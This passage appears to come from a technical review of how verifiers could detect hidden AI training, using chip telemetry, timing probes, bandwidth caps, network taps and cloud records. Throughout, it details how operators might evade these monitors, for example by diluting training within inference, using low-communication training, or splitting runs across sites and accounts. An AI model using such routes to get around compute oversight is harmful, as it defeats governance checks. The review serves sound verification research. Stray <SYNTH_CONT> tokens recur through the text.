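- training on *T* tokens takes 6*PT* FLOP
- inference on 3*T* tokens takes 2*P* × 3*T* = 6*PT* FLOP.

Suppose a chip's energy use corresponds to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the model has 10 billion parameters. The operator could have trained the model on one billion tokens or run inference on three billion. The energy reading fits both, and a verifier can rule out training only by showing that the operator processed three billion tokens. The verifier also needs to know the model's size, since a model three times as large would use the same energy to run inference on one billion tokens.

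Power at a given moment is even less informative than total energy, because training and inference can both keep a chip close to its power limit. Training just takes longer to process the same text. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference drew less power than training. Those measurements are useful evidence about how companies usually run inference, but the threefold difference in operations does not guarantee that inference will draw less power.

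Their classifier does not seem to depend on the threefold difference either. In the version they describe for deployment, one forest separates AI work from other computing, and a second separates training from inference. They withheld absolute levels of power and memory use from the second forest so that an evader could not fool it by matching those of an inference job. It has to rely on patterns over time, such as regular rises and falls. Those patterns may be good evidence of training, but no law of physics prevents an evader from changing them.

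The factor of three also refers to operations, which vary in how much energy they use. When a language model writes text one token at a time, much of the chip's work is moving data. Generating a token may therefore use more than a third of the energy of training on one.

If a verifier had a reliable limit on tokens and model size, a threefold excess would be easy to detect, because it is far larger than the 10 to 15% errors that the V100 estimator made on honest work. An evader could respond by hiding a little training among a lot of inference. If the operator trains on one token for every 20 it serves to customers, the total number of operations rises by only 15%, which is no larger than the estimator's ordinary error. But the hidden training then makes up only about 13% of the chips' work, so it takes nearly eight times as long as it would if the chips did nothing else. Energy accounting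 would then greatly slow the hidden training but not detect it. Rahman and Tajdari likewise argue that such dilution would be uneconomic for the largest models, though a state may be willing to pay more than a company.

The limit on tokens would have to come from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices on every data cable entering or leaving a data centre. Each device would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it in a secure facility. This could limit how many tokens an operator served to customers, but not how many it processed, because models also generate text that never leaves the building, such as long reasoning before a short answer or training data for other models. An operator could attribute extra energy use to that internal work, so the verifier would need another way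 to check it, such as re-running a sample.

### What a smart plug added

Rahman and Tajdari also compared the chip's own power readings with the power drawn at the wall. They plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, into a household smart plug that logged power once a second. They collected 13,571 pairs of readings over 49 runs. Thirteen of the runs were honest or idle, and the other 36 covered the single-chip evasions from the first four rounds.

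In the honest runs, the chip's reported power agreed fairly well with the power measured at the wall. Wall power was 0.97 times the chip's figure, plus a constant 76 watts for the rest of the computer. Individual readings typically differed from this formula by about 38 watts.

In ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the power reading at the wall exceeded the GPU's own reading by 68 to 80 watts. In four evasion families, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because the disguises made the computer's main processor work hard. The GPU's readings do not cover that processor, so the extra activity showed up only at the wall. An outside meter can therefore reveal activity that the GPU's readings miss, as well as confirm that those readings are accurate.

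The gain for detection was probably small in this case. The classifier had already caught three of the four families every time, even when they were held out, and it caught the fourth, a mixture of training and inference, 87% of the time. The two families from earlier rounds that it caught less often, at 59% and 80%, were not among the four. The plug test did not include the white-box evasions. Rahman and Tajdari expect a combined system to catch evasions that chip readings miss, but they did not build a classifier that used both sources.

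An extra 100 watts may also be harder to notice in a data centre, because one meter often covers many computers and their main processors do a lot of legitimate work, such as preparing data. The comparison would be most useful if each machine had its own meter and there were a record of how much processor activity each permitted job normally causes.

### Checks that do not rely on the chip's readings

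An owner with full control of a machine may be able to falsify every reading that Rahman and Tajdari used. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that both the chip and its host computer may report false information. Their verifier sends the chip problems to solve, checks the answers and measures how long they take, without using the readings. If the chip is busy with something else, the answers should arrive late.

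They built four such probes. One makes the chip search for a number that satisfies a condition, which takes many guesses in parallel. Because luck affects how long each search takes, the verifier needs many results before drawing a conclusion. Another is a calculation whose steps must run in order, which makes its timing more predictable. A third multiplies large matrices, which uses the same parts of the chip as most AI work.

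The fourth probe tests memory. The verifier fills much of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that has to read it. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, the chip must fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, fetching it this way delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, and over 550 measurements, response times with and without the data moved were easy to tell apart. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip, it pushed some of the test data out of memory and visibly slowed the answers.

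The probes also responded to smaller models. On a T4, an older and cheaper data-centre chip, the search puzzle took longer when a 1.1-billion-parameter model was running alongside it, and longer still with a 7-billion-parameter model.

This design drops a demanding assumption, but a late answer shows only that something else is using the chip, not whether it is training, inference or some other workload. Monfared and colleagues did not test whether the probes could distinguish training from inference. They also set no threshold for when an answer counts as late, and they say they have not quantified the rates of false alarms and missed violations. Their testbed results support the claim that the signal is measurable. The signal could still be useful where a rule leaves little to interpret, for example if an operator declares that a group of chips is switched on but idle.

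The probes also take resources from permitted work. In a ten-minute test, the three that run continuously raised power use and slowed the language model running alongside them. The memory probe hardly affected power use or speed because it ran only at random intervals, but its test data has to stay in memory throughout. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, 60 gigabytes of test data would leave about 20 for the operator's model. That would discourage cheating, but it would equally obstruct permitted work.

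The memory probe can be combined with a numerical fingerprint, which identifies a chip's model by the slightly different way each model rounds numbers. The fingerprint cannot distinguish two chips of the same model, so one could be substituted for the other. Monfared and colleagues accept this limitation, but a treaty inspector who wants to know about a particular chip could not accept it.

### More detailed counters

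*Wave*, which appeared at a computer-architecture conference in 2026, by contrast collects far more information from the chip. It uses an Nvidia profiling tool for programmers, which records detailed counts for each of the small programs that make up an AI workload. It works out which model dimensions are possible from these counts, then checks whether the model's size is at least, or at most, what the operator claims.

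The minimum-size check suits a customer who pays for a large model and suspects the provider is running a smaller one. The maximum-size check could help a verifier enforce a limit on the models an operator may run. It would also provide one of the two figures used in the energy argument, since the energy used per token depends on the size of the model.

The experiments covered two consumer chips and an H100. To test for errors in both directions, the researchers set the claimed size at 0.75 and 1.25 times the real size and checked whether the method correctly accepted or rejected each claim. For the maximum-size check, they also acted as an evader, rearranging the model's calculations to make it look smaller. The published data for this evasion test cover 14 configurations of one small set of layers, so it is a narrow test of robustness.

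According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* reached 87 to 93% accuracy but added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Its accuracy is not comparable with their own 98.2%, because *Wave* identifies the kind of model running during inference, not whether training is taking place. No operator could leave the tool running all the time with that slowdown, but a verifier could still use it for spot checks, perhaps while re-running a few minutes of declared work.

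The on-chip counters that Pedersen and colleagues used across Nvidia's production jobs fall between these two levels of detail. Their method needs only one counter and the chip's clock speed. It works with different number formats and requires no changes to the customer's software, so a data centre could collect the readings continuously. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding such counters to their nine readings, along with a measure of traffic on the direct links between chips. They have not yet tested how much either would improve detection of the families their classifier missed.

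## What have prototypes and simulations of network checks shown?

Network checks directly measure the traffic between chips, which none of Rahman and Tajdari's readings did. The simplest checks limit how much data may pass between groups of chips, on the theory that a tight limit would allow inference but prevent large-scale training. More elaborate checks record the data itself.

### Why training needs more traffic

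A large model does not fit on one chip, so operators spread each copy over a group of chips that exchange data constantly. They do this for both training and inference, so limiting data exchange inside a group would obstruct both. Only training requires the groups to exchange data with each other. Each group trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the text. At each step, it computes a gradient, which is a list of proposed changes with one number for every weight. The groups have to average their gradients before they continue, or their copies drift apart. In inference, each copy receives a user's text and returns an answer without needing data from the other copies.

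Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated both kinds of traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. For training, the calculation runs as follows:

- A gradient with 671 billion numbers of two bytes each takes up 1.342 × 10¹² bytes.
- Each group sends that much and receives that much in every step, or about 2.7 × 10¹² bytes in total.
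- If a step takes ten seconds, the average is 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, which they round to 10¹¹.

The inference estimate assumes a group of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, the group exchanges about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second with the outside, which the estimate rounds to 10⁶. Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

The training figure comes to about 30 gigabits a second for each of the 72 chips, which is well within the capacity of data-centre links. The inference figure is less reliable, because real services use far more than two bytes per token. A chatbot that streams its answer usually wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). If all 720,000 tokens a second went out that way,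 the group would send 144 megabytes (MB) a second, and the ratio would fall to the low thousands. An operator could avoid this by adding the formatting after the tokens cross the limited link, but it would have to redesign part of its service to do so.

### A limit tried on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then built a small version. They used two cloud servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters, and a database stored the readings every 15 seconds.

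For the forbidden activity, the researchers trained a conventional language model with 8 billion parameters and a smaller one in which only part of the model processes each token. For the permitted activity, they ran already trained models that produced text, images and short videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s on average, with brief spikes |
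| Image generation | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Ordinary training | 1–3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Long silences, then spikes of 150–200 MB/s |

The researchers set a limit of 1 MB/s. All inference traffic stayed below it once the models had loaded, while ordinary training traffic exceeded it at least a thousandfold. But they chose the limit largely by looking at graphs of these same runs and did not test it on separate ones. The text model also fitted on one server, so the link carried only requests and answers. A company that spreads one model over many servers would have to draw the boundary around all of them.

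The margin for images is thin. The 700 kB/s peaks came from a service that received one request every two seconds, and a busier one could easily exceed the limit. A fixed limit of 1 MB/s would also be too low for larger groups of chips, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated 1.4 MB/s for 72 chips. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief for a similar check from the company Lucid Computing, proposes 125 MB/s for a group of 72 chips, partly because image-heavy requests could need 30 to 60 MB/s. Per chip, that is only about three and a half times the limit of 1 MB/s for a two-chip server. Lucid Computing had not built the system when it published the brief, and the brief's figures came from an AI-generated analysis.

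Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the check, using DiLoCo, a published training method that needs little communication. The two servers each trained their own copy alone for 500 steps, then averaged their results. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes (TB) to about 100 gigabytes (GB). The saving is smaller than a 500-step interval would suggest, so the totals are probably reliable only as orders of magnitude.

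The monitor flagged the run anyway. Exchanges were rare, but each was large. An update to 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, which the text service would have needed 18 days to send. The result covers only the basic form of one evasion method. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test later versions of DiLoCo, which exchange the model a piece at a time while training continues and could produce a less conspicuous pattern.

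### Alerts and hard caps

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only alerts, which notify the verifier when traffic exceeds a limit. They did not run any training under a hard cap, which prevents traffic from exceeding the limit, but they argue that a cap of 1 MB/s would stop forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time.

Their traffic totals allow a rough estimate of what would have happened. The monitor kept a running count of bytes sent, so each transfer is counted once. It is unclear from the write-up whether the totals cover one server or both. If they cover both, each server sent half the total, and the transfers would take half as long because the link carries traffic in both directions at once.

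| | Data sent | Time at 1 MB/s, if one server sent it all | Time at 1 MB/s each, if both servers sent half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Over 10 TB | At least 116 days | At least 58 days |
| Low-communication training | About 100 GB | 28 hours | 14 hours |

At 2 GB/s, sending 10 TB takes about 83 minutes, so a hard cap would have made the ordinary run about 2,000 times as long. If an evader switched to DiLoCo, the transfers would have taken about 20 times as long as the uncapped ordinary run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a reasonable limit would slow training by about a hundredfold. On these numbers, their limit falls short of that against DiLoCo, the one evasion they tried.

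Training a larger model requires sending larger updates, which helps the verifier. At 1 MB/s, a full update to a 671-billion-parameter model would take more than 15 days to send. But Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose developers compressed updates 146-fold with a negligible loss of quality. The same compression would cut the 15 days to about two and a half hours. Computing 500 ten-second steps between updates would take nearly an hour and a half, so if the chips kept computing during the transfer, the cap would less than double the length of the run. This is a best case for the evader, because it assumes that heavy compression and rare exchanges still work together on a model about nine times the size of any that developers have publicly trained this way. Still, the protection a cap gives depends on how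 far training methods improve, and the verifier may have to lower the cap as they do.

Unlike a hard cap, which acts on the traffic itself, an alert on speed depends on how often the monitor takes readings. The monitor took one only every 15 seconds, and an exchange between servers can take milliseconds, so the alert could miss a burst between two readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore added an alert on total volume, set at 2 GB in an hour, which counts every burst. But 2 GB an hour is an average of only 0.56 MB/s, so over long periods the volume alert is stricter than the 1 MB/s limit. An image service that ran steadily at its 700 kB/s peak would send 2.5 GB an hour and trigger it.

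Loading a model is a problem for both. Before a server can answer requests, it needs a copy of the weights, which is about 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes per weight. The transfer would trigger both alerts, and under a 1 MB/s cap it would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare large transfers, or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts and that checks them first. The direction of traffic can also help distinguish loading from averaging, since loading moves data one way and averaging needs traffic both ways. But an evader could imitate any transfer that is allowed as an exception, and a server that checks weights has to examine content, which a limit on volume was meant to avoid.

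Some kinds of training may need little traffic between groups. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they went, so much of the computation is inference. Light fine-tuning may also need little traffic because it changes few weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither, and they acknowledge that the limit may not work against either. The limit also doesn't stop training that fits inside a single group. Because their monitor is software on the prover's own servers, a dishonest operator could falsify its reports.

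### Recording content with network taps

A limit on volume cannot show which model an operator is running, or whether the answers it sends out match the work it declared. A network tap can help check both because it copies the data. On an optical cable, a passive tap splits off part of the light, and the original signal continues slightly dimmer. An active tap receives the signal and retransmits it, which causes some delay but also lets the device change the data.

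The copy may contain trade secrets, so the verifier would normally keep only hashes of it. A hash is a short string that changes if the data changes and can't be used to reconstruct the data. The prover stores the original data for random spot checks, in which a secure facility re-runs the declared work.

Taps can go at the edge of a data centre or on the links inside it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, because relatively little data crosses that boundary. Optical taps inside would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, and they would probably have to sample the traffic because there is too much to capture in full. Copper cables, which are common within racks, are even harder to tap because nobody can passively split an electrical signal at these speeds. A copper tap would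 therefore need chip changes that only the manufacturers can make, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could produce one.

The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose sits at the edge of the network. It is meant to make it infeasible to get a forbidden workload's results out of the building secretly, not to detect the workload while it runs. This assumes that hidden work has little value if its results can never leave. The main difficulty is that neither side trusts the device. The verifier worries that the prover will hide messages in parts of the traffic that no fingerprint covers, such as packet timing or spare header fields, and the prover worries that the device will leak secrets to the verifier.

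The design addresses the verifier's worry by evening out the timing and overwriting the spare fields with random numbers. Both parties contribute to these numbers, so neither can choose them to carry a message. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the prover can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that nothing else went out. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and a feasibility estimate. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months from comparatively cheap parts. They leave re-running workloads to others.

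Amodo Design, the engineering firm that supplied the current sensor for the H200 experiment, has built and measured one component. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* reports how fast ordinary hardware can fingerprint data arriving over a 400-gigabit link, which carries up to 50 GB a second. One server generated artificial traffic and another, with a 32-core processor, computed a fingerprint for each frame, the unit in which Ethernet carries data. The second server kept up when frames were 1,500 bytes or more, but not when they were 512 bytes or less. Amodo also tried a network processor, a card that could be cheaper and more compact than a server, but the card's built-in accelerator managed only about 162 gigabits a second.

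The hash functions that kept up with 1,500-byte frames use a secret key. If only the verifier holds the key, the prover cannot forge a fingerprint, but it also cannot check that the device computed it correctly, which Cankaya and colleagues require. The only keyless function tested reached full speed only with 9,000-byte frames. Storage is also a burden, because a full link carries about 33 million 1,500-byte frames a second. At 16 bytes each, the fingerprints would add up to about 45 TB a day, and the prover would have to keep more than 4,000 TB of original data for each day of traffic. A verifier could shrink the record by combining fingerprints, but the prover would still need the originals.

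Amodo's experiment shows that one server can fingerprint one fast link under favourable conditions. The test did not run an AI workload or tap a working cable. Amodo says that using a server for every link seems unlikely to be acceptable in schemes that cover 10,000 links or more. It expects some schemes to need specialised chips, which it has not yet tried.

Published accounts of other hardware are less detailed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean, a company that Entrepreneur First describes as building software and hardware for AI data centres, prototyped a system with physical taps in 2025. They also credit Amodo with a tap prototype and a bandwidth limiter that runs on network processors. They give no measurements from any of the three. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, work on proving that taps are correctly installed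 is not on track, and red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Even a perfect fingerprinting device is of little use if the prover can run a cable around it, and secure installation may be as hard to achieve as speed.

### Training spread over many small sites

Limits and taps work only on links the verifier knows about. Rahman built a simulator to study a developer who avoids these checks by training one model across many small, unregistered sites joined by ordinary internet connections.

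In the main scenario, each site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the level above which one proposed treaty would require registration. The connections carry 100 megabits a second, and the developer has 740 days. Users of the simulator can change these figures, as well as the chip type, number of sites, model size, compression and number of steps between exchanges.

The simulator first works out how many operations the chips perform, *C*. It then reduces this figure to reflect what the developer loses by spreading the work out:

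*C*local = *C* × *η* and *C*quality = *C*local × *χ*

- *η* is the share of the work that would have been needed in a single data centre. It is the product of separate penalties for infrequent exchanges, for compression and for averaging many copies that have learned from different text. Averaging usually costs the most, with a factor between 0.15 and 0.90. When several sites share one copy of the model, compressing the data that passes between them adds another penalty.
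- *χ* is a penalty for a badly proportioned model. Small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more text than is efficient.

With 34 sites, for example, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Since *η* is 0.37, this is equivalent to 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations in one data centre, and with a *χ* of 0.625 the model is about as good as one from a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10²⁴. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ applies to the operations used in training, so this developer would be well past it, but the model would be weaker than one from a well-planned run of 10²⁵ operations in one data centre.

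| Target for *C*local | Sites | Cost of hardware | Quality equivalent to a well-planned run of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that developers could evade every existing or proposed compute threshold in this way. This conclusion depends most on extrapolation, because he fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The two-site result uses only two copies, so it goes beyond the experiments only in model size. The 34-site result involves ten times the parameters and about twice the copies. The result for 10²⁶ FLOP deserves much less confidence because it assumes 2,353 copies, nearly 150 times the experimental maximum. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good text and can keep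 the project secret for up to two years, though he finds that a six-month run would still pass the thresholds.

In the simulator, tighter bandwidth limits raise the cost of the hardware needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, from $31 million at 100 megabits a second to $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Ten megabits a second is 1.25 MB/s, close to the prototype's limit. At that speed, the developer needs about 90 times as many sites as at 100 megabits to perform roughly the same number of operations, because the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Most of the deterrent effect comes between 30 and 10 megabits a second, so a limit set slightly too high would lose much of it.

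Rahman nevertheless rejects bandwidth caps as a defence against hidden sites. Fast internet costs almost nothing compared with the chips, and no government could audit every broadband customer. This objection does not apply to a registered data centre, where inspectors can find and control the cables. For hidden sites, he recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and making operators register any cluster with a large amount of memory. The memory rule addresses a gap left by counting chips only by speed. Fifty older A100 chips count as slightly fewer than 16 H100s but hold about three times as much memory, which makes them attractive for this kind of training.

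### Runs split between cloud providers

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) study cloud customers who split a training run among accounts or providers, which they compare to money launderers breaking a large payment into small ones. The parts can run one after another, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, or at the same time, exchanging data regularly.

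Seferis and Fist's proposal needs information that cloud companies mostly collect already: who the customer is, how many operations each job could perform, how fast it runs, how much data passes between its servers and how much it exchanges with other jobs. The companies would share this information with each other or with a regulator. The proposal includes two algorithms for using it.

The first sorts individual jobs by comparing their total operations, speed and internal bandwidth with three thresholds. A job is classed as training if it reaches all three thresholds, and as potential training if it reaches one or two. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one because an evader may combine many smaller jobs. The suggested value is 10²⁴ for a legal threshold of 10²⁶.

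The second algorithm looks for combinations among all of a customer's suspicious jobs within a period. It adds up jobs that ran in sequence, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. When a total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years, the algorithm refers the customer for inspection.

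Seferis and Fist argue that this would catch every form of splitting they could identify, as long as parts that run side by side have to exchange a noticeable amount of data. They acknowledge it would fail if developers learned to train the parts almost independently and combine them at the end. The prototype gives their assumption some support, since a hundredfold reduction in traffic still left exchanges that were easy to see. Rahman's results weaken it, because his simulated developers need less than 40 megabits a second per site to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and he argues that they could make such traffic look irregular without slowing the training. A cloud company can notice this more easily than an internet provider, because it also sees how hard the customer's chips are working.

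Another weakness is that the second algorithm examines one customer at a time, so it depends on the companies recognising that several accounts belong to the same developer. A state could easily set up front companies to hide the connection. An evader could also split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into several hundred jobs, each below 10²⁴ FLOP. The first algorithm could then flag them only by their speed or internal bandwidth.

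Seferis and Fist ran no experiments or simulations of either algorithm, on real or invented records, and they give no numbers for most of the thresholds, so nobody knows how often the algorithms would flag an honest customer. They consider false alarms tolerable because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. But a low threshold would also flag large scientific simulations and popular chatbots, and a regulator would need some way to clear them without inspecting each one.

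## When does a result from a few chips hold for a data centre?

Nearly all the experiments described so far ran on one to eight chips, while a treaty would apply to data centres that hold tens of thousands. Even a careful test can lack external validity, meaning that its results may not hold outside the test conditions. A data centre differs from a test bench in the type and number of chips, how the chips share a model, the work they do and the disruptions of daily operation. Some of these differences make a detector look worse on the bench than it would be in use, but those that make it look better are more dangerous for a verifier.

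### Chip type

The clearest measurement comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Rahman and Tajdari built a separate classifier from the readings of each of nine GPU models and tested it on the other eight. Classifiers built on one data-centre chip were right more than 90% of the time on other data-centre chips, but those built on one consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

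A program that ignored the readings and always gave the same answer would do about as well as the classifier. The paper's error rates imply that about 54% of the 30-second windows in the full dataset contained training, so always answering "not training" would be right about 46% of the time. The accuracy score doesn't show whether the classifier's errors were mostly missed training or permitted work flagged as training.

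Rahman and Tajdari then trained each classifier on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the remaining one. The classifiers scored perfectly on eight of the nine models. The score on the B200 was 99.8% in the paper's table and 99.4% in its text.

The contrast probably arises because decision trees classify jobs by whether readings are above or below certain cut-offs. The laptop card has 6 GB of memory and the B200 has 192 GB. A rule such as "more than 5 GB in use" might separate jobs well on the laptop, but almost every job on a B200 would exceed it. When the data cover eight chip models, few cut-offs work on all of them, so the trees have to rely more on patterns that the chips share. The workloads also differed. A laptop can't train a model with 70 billion parameters, so a classifier built on the laptop had no examples of large models.

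The near-perfect scores need careful interpretation because most of the held-out chips had close relatives among the other eight, such as the two versions of the A100. The training data probably also included many of the same workloads run on those other chips. On the laptop, a classifier trained on the laptop's own runs scored 95.1%, while one trained only on other chips scored 100%. Training on more kinds of work apparently mattered more than training on the same chip. The test seems to have used only undisguised work, and every chip came from Nvidia. It is good evidence that a verifier could recognise honest workloads on a new Nvidia chip, but it doesn't show whether the classifier could handle a new disguise or chips from AMD, Huawei or Google.

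For someone with a small budget, a consumer card is therefore useful for building and debugging a detector but poorly suited to setting its thresholds. Testing a variety of GPUs need not be expensive, since the whole dataset took only about 117 GPU-hours. An experimenter would probably learn more from renting six GPU models for a few hours each than from renting one for a week. It is unknown whether the three consumer cards helped at all, but repeating the test without them would show this.

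The way power draw varies over time can also change with the chip. For *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on four Nvidia chip models. The H100 and H200 completed training steps faster and more regularly than the older chips, and their power draw was higher and rose and fell more steeply. A detector that looks for power swings at a particular frequency would therefore need recalibrating for each chip generation.

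### Number of chips

The FLOP estimator's error was larger on the two V100s than on the Jetson, but too many other things differed between the setups to isolate the effect of adding a chip. In principle, adding chips reduces the percentage error in the total if each chip's error is random, but not if all the chips share the same error. If each chip's estimate is off by a random 10%, the errors partly cancel, and the total for 10,000 chips is off by only about 0.1%. If the estimator's figure for energy per operation is instead 10% wrong for the kind of model being run, the total stays about 10% off however many chips there are. The 41% underestimate on the V100s was a shared error, because it came from settings that a developer could apply to every chip.

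For telling training from inference by power, scale seems to help the verifier. The best evidence is now a few years old. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, measured power in Microsoft's cloud, mainly to find out how many more servers would fit under the same supply. Their study is often called POLCA, after the power-management system it proposes. They first measured single servers and then checked the findings against clusters in commercial use:

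| Power across rows of racks | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, as a share of the power supplied | 97% | 79% |
| Largest rise within two seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small variations |

On a single server, training and inference reached similar peaks in power use. Patel and colleagues saw a difference only when they added up the power use of many servers. In training, all the chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. In inference, a chip uses a burst of power to read each request, but requests reach different servers at different moments, so the bursts mostly even out. A test on one server would therefore underestimate how well a meter for a whole cluster could distinguish training from inference.

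Nobody in those clusters was trying to hide anything, and the inference workload was an interactive service. A company that processes large batches of text overnight might not show the same daily cycle. Wang and colleagues note that power swings from large training jobs can strain the grid badly enough to require changes to software and hardware, or energy storage. An honest operator that smooths its power use for this reason also removes some of the signal, so the 2024 figures may make detection look easier than it would be on a newer cluster.

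Scale also makes small violations harder to detect from outside. If 100 chips out of 10,000 switch from idling to secret training, total chip power rises by at most 1% of its maximum. A meter on the whole building therefore suits a rule about very large training runs better than a rule about small ones.

### Ways of splitting a model

Two operators with the same chips and the same model can divide the work differently. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model. In layer-wise splitting, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next chip. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Developers of the largest models combine these methods.

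How a model is spread across chips affects what a power meter records. Chips that hold copies of the model do the same step at the same time, so the whole machine's power rises sharply. With layer-wise splitting, one chip may work while another waits, which can make the total smoother. Wang and colleagues measure this by dividing the size of the machine's steepest power changes by the sum of the steepest changes on its separate chips. A ratio near one means the chips' power rises and falls together, and a lower ratio means the changes partly cancel out.

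Almost all the evidence on disguised training across several chips comes from data parallelism. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 72 undisguised runs in which each chip kept a full copy of the model and 152 in which the chips stored one copy between them. All four of their multi-chip evasion families were variations on the full-copy method. The detection rate of at least 99.6% may not hold for an evader who splits a model by layers across many machines, and nobody knows whether such training would be easier or harder to detect.

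### The mix of workloads

Even if a detector has the same error rates in a data centre as on the bench, more of its flags will be wrong if training makes up less of the work. When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged a window as training, it was right 97.4% of the time, but more than half of the windows in their dataset contained training. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that inference may account for over 90% of the computing that language models use. With the same error rates, the classifier's flags would be right about 78% of the time if training filled 10% of the windows, and about 25% of the time if it filled 1%.

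**Experiments.** Researchers run many short jobs that never become products. In 2021, the GPU section of the MIT Supercloud, a university cluster that ran such jobs, had 224 machines with two V100s each, the same chip as in the workstation experiment. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) found in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* that 85% of GPU jobs used one chip and that the median job lasted about four minutes. The median single-chip job kept its GPU only 23% busy, and half of the jobs that spanned several machines hardly used their GPUs. The 80% filter in the two FLOP experiments would have excluded most of these jobs, so the experiments' error rates don't apply to them. The error would probably be larger, because fixed overheads would make up more of the energy.

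A classifier's accuracy on short runs may also differ from its accuracy on long ones. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used 3,430 labelled training jobs from the same cluster to test whether a classifier could tell which of 26 types of neural network was running. One method was right 93% of the time when given a minute from the middle of a job and 82% when given the first minute. The researchers suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data. If this also applies to telling training from inference, classifiers tested on short runs may do better halfway through a long one. But Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also uses clues from the first 30 seconds, so it could do better or worse on a long run than in short tests.

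**Reinforcement learning** consists largely of inference, so an honest run may resemble the mixtures of training and inference that Rahman and Tajdari built as disguises. Their list of training runs has no category for reinforcement learning. A detector that judges 30 seconds at a time would probably miss some of the training, but no one has measured how much. A rule that limits training would also have to specify whether the inference part counts towards the limit.

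**Fine-tuning** matters because a treaty may limit only large training runs. In that case, many companies will be fine-tuning models legally, and even a perfect training detector would flag them all, so the verifier should expect more false alarms than the bench test suggests. Researchers also use fine-tuning as a stand-in for training a model from scratch, because it fits on a few chips. Patel and colleagues did this on single servers and then compared the results with large training clusters, which is a sensible way to check a stand-in.

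The energy that inference uses per token depends on how many requests a chip handles at once. Wang and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 17 to 72 when a chip handled 256 requests at once instead of one. A verifier who measured the energy per token with one user and applied it to a busy service would greatly overestimate the energy the service needed, and an evader could hide training in the difference.

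Non-AI computing is the least predictable part of a data centre's workload. Rahman and Tajdari's tests left out large data-processing jobs, so nobody knows how many of these their classifier would flag.

### The noise of daily operation

Real clusters have many stalls, repairs and missing records, which experimenters try to keep out of bench tests. The newest detailed data come from *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which reports readings taken once a second from 756 GPUs of six Nvidia models at a university for 31 days in February and March 2026. The monitoring used less than 0.05% of each machine's main processor, which supports the claim that collecting chip readings on a large scale takes little computing power.

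Among jobs that lasted at least two hours, chips spent 61% of their time doing visible work. For 24% of the time, no program was loaded. For the other 15%, a program was loaded but doing almost nothing, often because it was waiting for data. Training jobs spent about 13% of their running time in this loaded but idle state. Rahman and Tajdari also used idle gaps as a disguise, so ordinary delays can look like an attempt at evasion. A classifier could therefore miss training, flag permitted work, or both.

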